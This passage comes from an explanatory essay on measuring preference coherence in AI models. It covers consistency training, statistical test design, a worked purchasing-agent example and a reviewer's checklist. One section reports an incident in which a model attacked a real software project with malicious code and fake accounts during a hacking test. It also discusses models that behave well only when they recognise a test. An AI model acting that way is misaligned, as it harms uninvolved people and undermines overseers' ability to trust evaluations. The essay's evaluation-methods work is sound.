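A model can satisfy such a penalty in useless ways, for example by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself. Pres and colleagues therefore want to keep rewarding helpful answers during the same training. Consistency can also make a fault more uniform. Africa and Mani point out in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) that this kind of training rewards agreement without needing correct answers, and a model's answers can agree on something false or harmful. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which trains models to act as they describe themselves, includes a case in which a model's stated rule doesn't match its willingness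 to comply with a request. Training can remove the mismatch by making the model refuse or by relaxing the rule.

Training alone doesn't disqualify a model from being coherent. People who learn arithmetic by practising sums have learned more than the exercises if they can also check a restaurant bill. Whether a model trained in this way has become coherent or has only learned the test depends on how far its consistency extends beyond what the developers trained.

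Pres and colleagues hope that training for consistency will generalize widely, as training on some instructions teaches a model to follow others, but they don't test this. Other evidence is mixed. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained models to answer equivalent questions alike in different languages, and consistency improved significantly across 26 languages. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) studies models that judge whether a case breaks any of several rules. Their verdict on all the rules together should match their verdicts on each rule alone. In preliminary experiments, models trained on examples of consistent answers tended to do poorly on new cases. Buchanan and Foster's training removed position bias but made one of two models worse at ignoring a third portfolio.

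A tester can check subjects, formats and axioms that the training left out. Any new axiom must follow from the same claim about the agent as the trained ones. If the claim is that a model has a stable ranking, Allais's choices are a bad check because they aren't circular, so an agent with a stable ranking could make them. A better check is to offer five options at once. An agent with a stable ranking should choose the option it prefers to each of the other four when they are offered in pairs.

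Suppose a developer has penalised circles among pairs of consumer goods, with answers given as single letters. The tester runs the model from before and after that training:

| Test | Inconsistent before | Inconsistent after |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of goods, one-letter answers (trained) | 12% | 1% |
| Pairs of holidays, one-letter answers (new subject) | 13% | 3% |
| Pairs of goods, written advice to a customer (new format) | 14% | 12% |
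| Best of five goods, compared with choices between pairs (new axiom) | 20% | 18% |

This model has learned to avoid circular preferences when it answers with a letter, even on new subjects, but it has not acquired a ranking that also guides its advice or its choices from longer lists. Long conversations are another useful format to hold back from training, because *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* reports that current models' personas still drift over long sessions.

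Outside testers often can't get the version of the model from before the training. They can still ask the developer which kinds of consistency it rewarded, and give the most weight to results on other kinds. They should also repeat the earlier check that a model responds when an option improves, to rule out a fixed but meaningless ranking.

### When a model recognises the test

A model can also behave well because it suspects a test. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes a case where this possibility makes a comparison between model generations hard to interpret. In July 2026, the institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge inside a simulated network. The model submitted malicious code to a real, unrelated software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting the code. The institute says that no real-world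 harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the model's cyber safeguards.

The institute's technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), replayed the incident with simulated tools. Before each replay, the researchers inserted as many as 16 pieces of information into the model's summary of its earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers asked it directly in the same situation, it usually said that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the task. Adding an instruction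 not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

For a coherence test, this gap between what a model says and what it does is itself a finding. A questionnaire would have recorded a sound judgement that had no effect on the model's actions. The gap also depended on the question. Most of the other models tested attacked in situations where they said a real person would be harmed, but when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

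The researchers then built 100 simulated hacking challenges and ran eight models on them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. The rate was much lower for the Claude models released after it, at 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 0% for Opus 5.5. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose with newer releases, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra.

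Those later Claude models also suspected much more often that the challenge was a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Anthropic may have trained the newer models to respect the limits of a task, or the models may have behaved well because they recognised the test. Järviniemi and colleagues say that they can't confidently attribute the fall to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about the explanation.

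Suspecting that the surroundings are simulated is different from suspecting a test of alignment. This suspicion could make a model more willing to attack, because it may think nobody will be hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs, so its 32% rate may overstate what it would do on the real internet. But models also make such statements when they are wrong, as Mythos 5 did in the incident. The researchers therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says its surroundings are simulated.

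Simple arithmetic, which the technical report does not include, limits the second reading. Suppose a model attacks in 1% of all runs and mentions a possible test in 90% of them. Even if every attack came from the other 10% of runs, its attack rate in those runs would be only 10%. For that rate to match Mythos 5's 60%, the model would have to mention a test in more than 98% of all runs. Openly stated suspicion is unlikely to explain the whole improvement unless the model voices it in almost every run.

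Unstated suspicion of a test could explain more of the model's behavior. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the challenge was for, it identified a test of alignment in 45% of its answers, though it had raised the idea unprompted in 2% of runs. The question may have prompted some of those answers, but a model's silence doesn't prove that it suspected nothing.

Experiments, for example telling Mythos 5 that the challenge tests its alignment, could separate the two readings better than counting remarks. If its attack rate stays near 60%, recognising a test isn't enough to produce the newer models' behaviour, and training becomes the better explanation. If the rate falls almost to zero, recognition could explain the improvement, though it might not be the cause.

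The more direct experiment is to give the newer models a test that they can't recognise. If they still don't attack, their training has probably worked, while a sharp rise in attacks would suggest that they had held back because they recognised the earlier tests. Such tests are hard to build, but Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, produced test transcripts that the models they examined could not reliably tell from real use. It would also help if developers searched records of real work for the same kinds of unsanctioned action.

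Most coherence tests are much easier for a model to recognise than a simulated hacking challenge, because hardly any user asks for 900 one-letter choices between odd pairs of outcomes. A tester can hide the same choices in ordinary work, for instance by having a purchasing agent choose between suppliers A and B on Monday, B and C on Wednesday, and A and C on Friday, with other tasks in between and no memory of its earlier choices. Suppose the old model's choices are circular in 8% of triples in the questionnaire and 9% in the hidden version, while the new model's are circular in 2% and 8%. Running both models on both versions, as in the crossed design for scaffolds, shows that nearly all the improvement is in the questionnaire. That could be because the new model recognises the questionnaire, has trained on similar ones or finds short questions easier. To find out which, the tester can tell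 the new model, in its role as purchasing agent, that its choices are part of a consistency test and leave everything else unchanged. If its circular choices then fall from 8% to 2% of triples, it can choose consistently at work but does so only when it recognises that it is being tested.

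## A complete test worked through, from question to verdict

A company has replaced its purchasing agent and wants to know whether the newer agent's choices are more coherent than the older one's on tasks that both can do. The company, agents and results are invented, but the scores are of a realistic size. When *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) had three language models judge long answers to questions, their preferences formed circles in 4.7%, 12.2% and 15.3% of cases.

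### Outcomes, items and trials

In each task, the agent buys one piece of office equipment, choosing between two offers. Coherence here means its choices fit one utility function over price, delivery day and months of warranty. The tester lists these three attributes first and shows the list to a colleague, who points out that a buyer might reasonably trust some sellers more than others. So the tester makes up new seller names for every question, so that no seller has a reputation. The exploitability check uses money as its resource, and the tester instructs the agent to save money where it can.

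A program then generates 480 fresh sets of seven offers, with each set for a different product. No offer beats another on all three features, so every choice involves a trade-off. In half the sets, both offers in a choice fit on one page. In the other half, the agent has to gather the details from a dozen emails and documents.

Seven offers make 21 pairs. The agent sees each pair twice, once in each order, each time in a new conversation with an empty memory. A choice counts only if the agent buys the same offer both times. If it switches when the order changes, the tester records a reversal and leaves out every triple that contains that pair.

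Adding more sets would help more than adding more trials per pair. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), asking every question twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds, a limit that doesn't apply to adding new questions. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier answers, because this changes the model's behaviour and can make the average score noisier.

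Each model runs in both the older and the newer scaffold. That makes 480 × 21 × 2 = 20,160 purchases for each of the four combinations, or about 81,000 in all.

For the exploitability check, the tester takes 200 circles from each model. The agent starts with one of the three offers on order and can pay $5 to switch to another. Three switches bring it back to its original order and leave it $15 poorer. In separate conversations, the tester proposes the switches in the opposite direction.

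The models use their default reasoning settings, but the tester also reruns a sample of sets with reasoning off, because reasoning could hide circular preferences. Kaplan (2026) reports a similar effect in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, then asked whether it would take more resources or power than its task needed. With reasoning on, the model gave acceptable answers about as often as a version trained only on good advice, but with reasoning off, it did so 30 percentage points less often.

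### What the control agents score

Before running either model, the tester sends the control agents through the same prompts and scoring code:

| Control agent | Circles with one answer per pair | Pairs with the same choice in both orders | Circles among the remaining triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Always buys the lower offer number (redrawn each time) | 25% | 50% | 25% |
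| Always buys the first offer | 25% | 0% | No triples remain |
| Ranks the offers but slips on 5% of answers | 4.75% | 90.5% | 0.3% |
| Always buys the cheapest | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Requiring the same choice in both orders removes most slips, because an agent would have to make the same mistake twice. Occasional slips therefore can't explain a score well above 0.3%.

The last row shows a gap in the test, because an agent that looks only at price gets a perfect score. To fix this, the tester adds some questions in which the cheapest offer takes sixty days to arrive instead of two, and checks that the agent sometimes changes its choice.

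### How many triples are enough

Suppose the tester wants an 80% chance of telling a 6% rate of circles from a 4% rate, at the usual 5% significance level. Each agent then needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.06 × 0.94 + 0.04 × 0.96) / 0.02² ≈ 1,860 triples.

This formula assumes that the triples are independent, but triples from the same set share pairs, so one mistake can create up to five circles. If mistakes are independent and equally likely on every pair, the number of circles in sets of seven has about 2.7 times the variance it would have with independent triples. The tester therefore needs about 5,000 triples, or 144 sets. Sets of seven still require fewer pairs than separate triples, since 144 sets contain 3,024 pairs and 1,860 separate triples would contain 5,580.

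Some products are harder to choose between than others, and in a pilot on 30 sets, which the tester doesn't reuse, the variance is three times what independent triples would give. That raises the requirement further, to 5,580 triples. From the pilot, the tester also expects only half the triples to pass the check for reversals, and the two models to be equally successful on only two-thirds of the sets. Dividing 5,580 by 1/2 and by 2/3 gives 16,740 triples, or 478 sets, which the tester rounds up to 480.

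Miller reports a case in which related questions mattered even more. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent, so the test would need about nine times as many questions to reach the precision that calculation implied. The 2,400 triples of questions that Wang and colleagues checked for circles also overlap, because they came from only 20 unconnected groups of ten questions.

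The tester calculates the margin of error by resampling whole sets:

1. Draw 480 sets at random from the 480, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Recalculate both models' scores and the difference between them.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Resampling single triples would make the range too narrow. Resampling whole sets also keeps both models' answers together, so the comparison is paired, though pairing can't remove slips that each model makes independently. Kotawala, in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, warns that a common shortcut for paired comparisons gives only half the required sample size when two models are close. On one public leaderboard, 11 of 40 pairwise rankings were too close to call.

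Some tests compare items from a single pool, as *Utility Engineering* did, so there are no separate sets to resample. *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data* (2013) explains that errors are probably correlated across pairs that share a member, and offers a correction. The tester can also resample the items and keep all the answers about the items drawn. This method is called the vertex bootstrap, and the software package *Snowboot* (2019) provides it for networks. For circles, the tester skips any triple that contains the same item twice.

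### Writing the rule before the data

The tester now registers the plan publicly. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much freedom a tester has without this step. Vaccaro used 2,430 versions of a test of whether language models' estimates are pulled towards a number they have just seen. The versions differed in model, prompt, question and treatment of outliers, and their results ranged from a strongly positive effect to a strongly negative one.

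The plan follows Vaccaro's template and contains the exact model versions, the full prompts, the rules for unreadable answers and the main analysis. It also includes the number of prompts the tester tried in the pilot. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) adds a safeguard, a published digital fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone edited the plan.

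The main score is the newer model's lead, in percentage points, on the sets where both models are equally successful, averaged over the two scaffolds. The verdict depends on its margin of error:

- The newer model is more coherent if the 95% interval lies entirely above zero, and less coherent if it lies entirely below.
- The models are practically equal if the 90% interval lies between −1.5 and 1.5 points.
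- Any other result leaves the question open.

A very precise test could find a lead that is real but too small to matter, and the tester would report both findings. The rule for equality uses a 90% interval because it combines two tests, one to rule out a large lead and one to rule out a large deficit, each at the 5% level.

Some economists have argued that registration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes it easier to try many versions and report only the one that worked. A harder objection is that a tester can try many versions before registering, then register only the one that worked. The template includes the pilot history, but can't ensure that testers report it truthfully.

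Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a stronger protection, in which the tester registers the plan and then runs it on the first suitable model released afterwards. They tried this on two questions where they knew there was no effect. When a choice of prompt and settings produced a false effect on one model, it failed to do so on the next model in 73.9% of cases for one question and 72.7% for the other. About a quarter of the false results survived, so a tester still needs fresh items and control agents. The company already has both agents, so it can use this protection only from the next release onward.

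### The result after each correction

These are the invented results:

| Comparison | Circles, older model | Circles, newer model | Newer model's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model in its own scaffold, one answer per pair | 14.0% | 7.0% | 7.0 points (5.9 to 8.1) |
| Position bias removed | 8.2% | 5.0% | 3.2 points (1.9 to 4.5) |
| Both models in both scaffolds | 7.3% | 5.6% | 1.7 points (0.7 to 2.7) |
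| Only sets on which both are equally successful | 5.4% | 5.1% | 0.3 points (−0.9 to 1.5) |

A tester who had asked about each pair once and stopped at the first row would have reported that the newer agent makes half as many circles.

More than half of that lead disappears when position bias is removed. The older model reversed its choice on 18% of pairs when the offers swapped places, and the newer model on 7%. Real models differ in a similar way. When Wang and colleagues had models choose between tasks, those that reasoned first had an average position bias equivalent to picking the same position 64% of the time when two tasks were equally attractive, compared with 92% for models that did not reason.

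The newer scaffold makes an agent write a table of the offers before it buys. This alone reduces the older model's circles from 8.2% to 6.4%. The newer model's rate is 2.0 points lower than the older model's in the older scaffold and 1.4 points lower in the newer one, for an average of 1.7.

For the last row, the tester checked in separate runs whether each model could find an offer's price, delivery day and warranty. On 320 sets, both models got all the details right in at least 19 of 20 runs in each scaffold. A weaker model can pass this check by luck, so the tester repeated it on those sets and found success rates of 97% and 98%. The older model often misread the offers in the other 160 sets. On those sets, the older model made circles in 11.1% of triples and the newer model in 6.6%. Most of the newer model's remaining lead therefore came from reading the offers more accurately.

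The 90% interval for the final lead runs from −0.7 to 1.3 points. By the registered rule, the two models are practically equal in coherence on tasks that both can do, though a lead of up to 1.3 points is possible. The newer agent is still the better buy, because the company will use it with its own scaffold and on documents that the older model misreads.

In the exploitability check, the older model followed its circle all the way round, losing $15, in 22% of conversations, and the newer model did so in 19%. In the opposite direction, they did so in 2% and 1%. So some of the circles do cost money, and agreeing to every offer doesn't explain the losses. With 200 conversations per model, the difference between 22% and 19% could easily be due to chance.

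### Deciding between the two views

Both models' choices form circles in about 5% of triples, far more than the 0.3% for a control agent that ranks the offers but makes mistakes in 5% of its answers. If incoherence is disappearing as models improve, later models' rates should move towards 0.3% on new items, even when we compare only tasks that all the models can do. If incoherence is lasting, the rate should level off well above 0.3%, or stay higher on long tasks than on short ones.

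Wang and colleagues found fewer circles in more capable models, but Rabanser and colleagues found that agents built on larger models are often less consistent between attempts, even though their calibration, robustness and safety generally improve.

One of the invented results favours the lasting view. On the 320 matched sets, the older model made circles in 4.2% of triples on short tasks and 6.9% on long ones, and the newer model in 3.9% and 6.6%. Averaged over both models, the gap is 2.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 4.1. Misreading can't explain much of this gap, because both models read nearly all these offers correctly.

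Two generations can't establish a trend. If there were no trend, four scores would fall steadily by chance one time in 24, and five scores one time in 120. A tester who would also have reported a steady rise has to double those chances, to 8.3% for four generations and 1.7% for five. Five is therefore a sensible minimum. All five models have to answer the same fresh sets, and the tester has to match their success again when adding each new model.

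The registered rule for five generations could be:

- **Incoherence is disappearing** if the scores fall in order and the newest model's 95% interval lies below 1.3%, within one point of the control agent, on both short and long tasks.
- **Incoherence is lasting** if the last three scores are all clearly above 1.3% and practically equal to each other. It also counts as lasting if all five models make more circles on long tasks and the newest model's gap is clearly above zero. If length made no difference, five gaps in the same direction would occur only one time in 32.
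- **Neither view wins** if both conditions hold or neither does.

The thresholds are a matter of judgement, but the tester has to choose them before the models exist. A steady fall from 5% to 3% would be inconclusive, because the fall could continue or stop at 3%.

Some results would favour neither view even if the scores met one of the conditions:

- The circles disappear when the agent makes all three choices in one conversation. It may then be switching between coherent rankings, as Chawla and colleagues suggest some models do, and the main score would measure how often it switches.
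- Newer models make fewer circles because they consider only the price.
- The scores fall in one scaffold and rise in the other.
- The improvement appears in the questionnaire but not when the tester hides the same choices in ordinary work.
- So many choices reverse with the order that few triples remain, and those are the easy ones.

### A checklist for judging someone else's test

Many published tests leave out basic checks. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that their developers rarely used statistical tests. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), which cites the same review, only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. A reader can put these questions to any coherence test:

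| Question | Bad sign |
|---|---|
| Does the test concern choices, stated probabilities or both? | The report just says "coherence" |
| Which outcomes count as the same? | There is no list, or the testers wrote it after seeing the answers |
| How often does a random chooser pass? | Often, or nobody checked |
| Can an agent with firm preferences pass if it slips on 5% of its answers? | One slip is enough to fail |
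| What do agents score if they do nothing, always give the same answer or always pick the first option? | They do well |
| Did the agent see the options in both orders? | The order was fixed, or the report gives only an average |
| Did the testers fit a utility function? | They didn't try it on hidden choices or random answers |
| How did they calculate the margin of error? | They treated overlapping triples or repeated answers as independent |
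| Did the models have the same scaffold, token budget and reasoning setting? | The newer model also had newer tools |
| Could every model do the tasks? | Misreading counts as incoherence |
| Could a model have seen the items or trained on the rule? | The items are paraphrases of published ones |
| Would the agent really accept the losing trades? | The testers only calculated the loss, or offered the trades in one direction |
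| When did the testers choose the main score and the rule for a verdict? | After seeing the results, or they don't say |
| If they found no difference, how large a difference could they have missed? | They treat "not significant" as "equal" |
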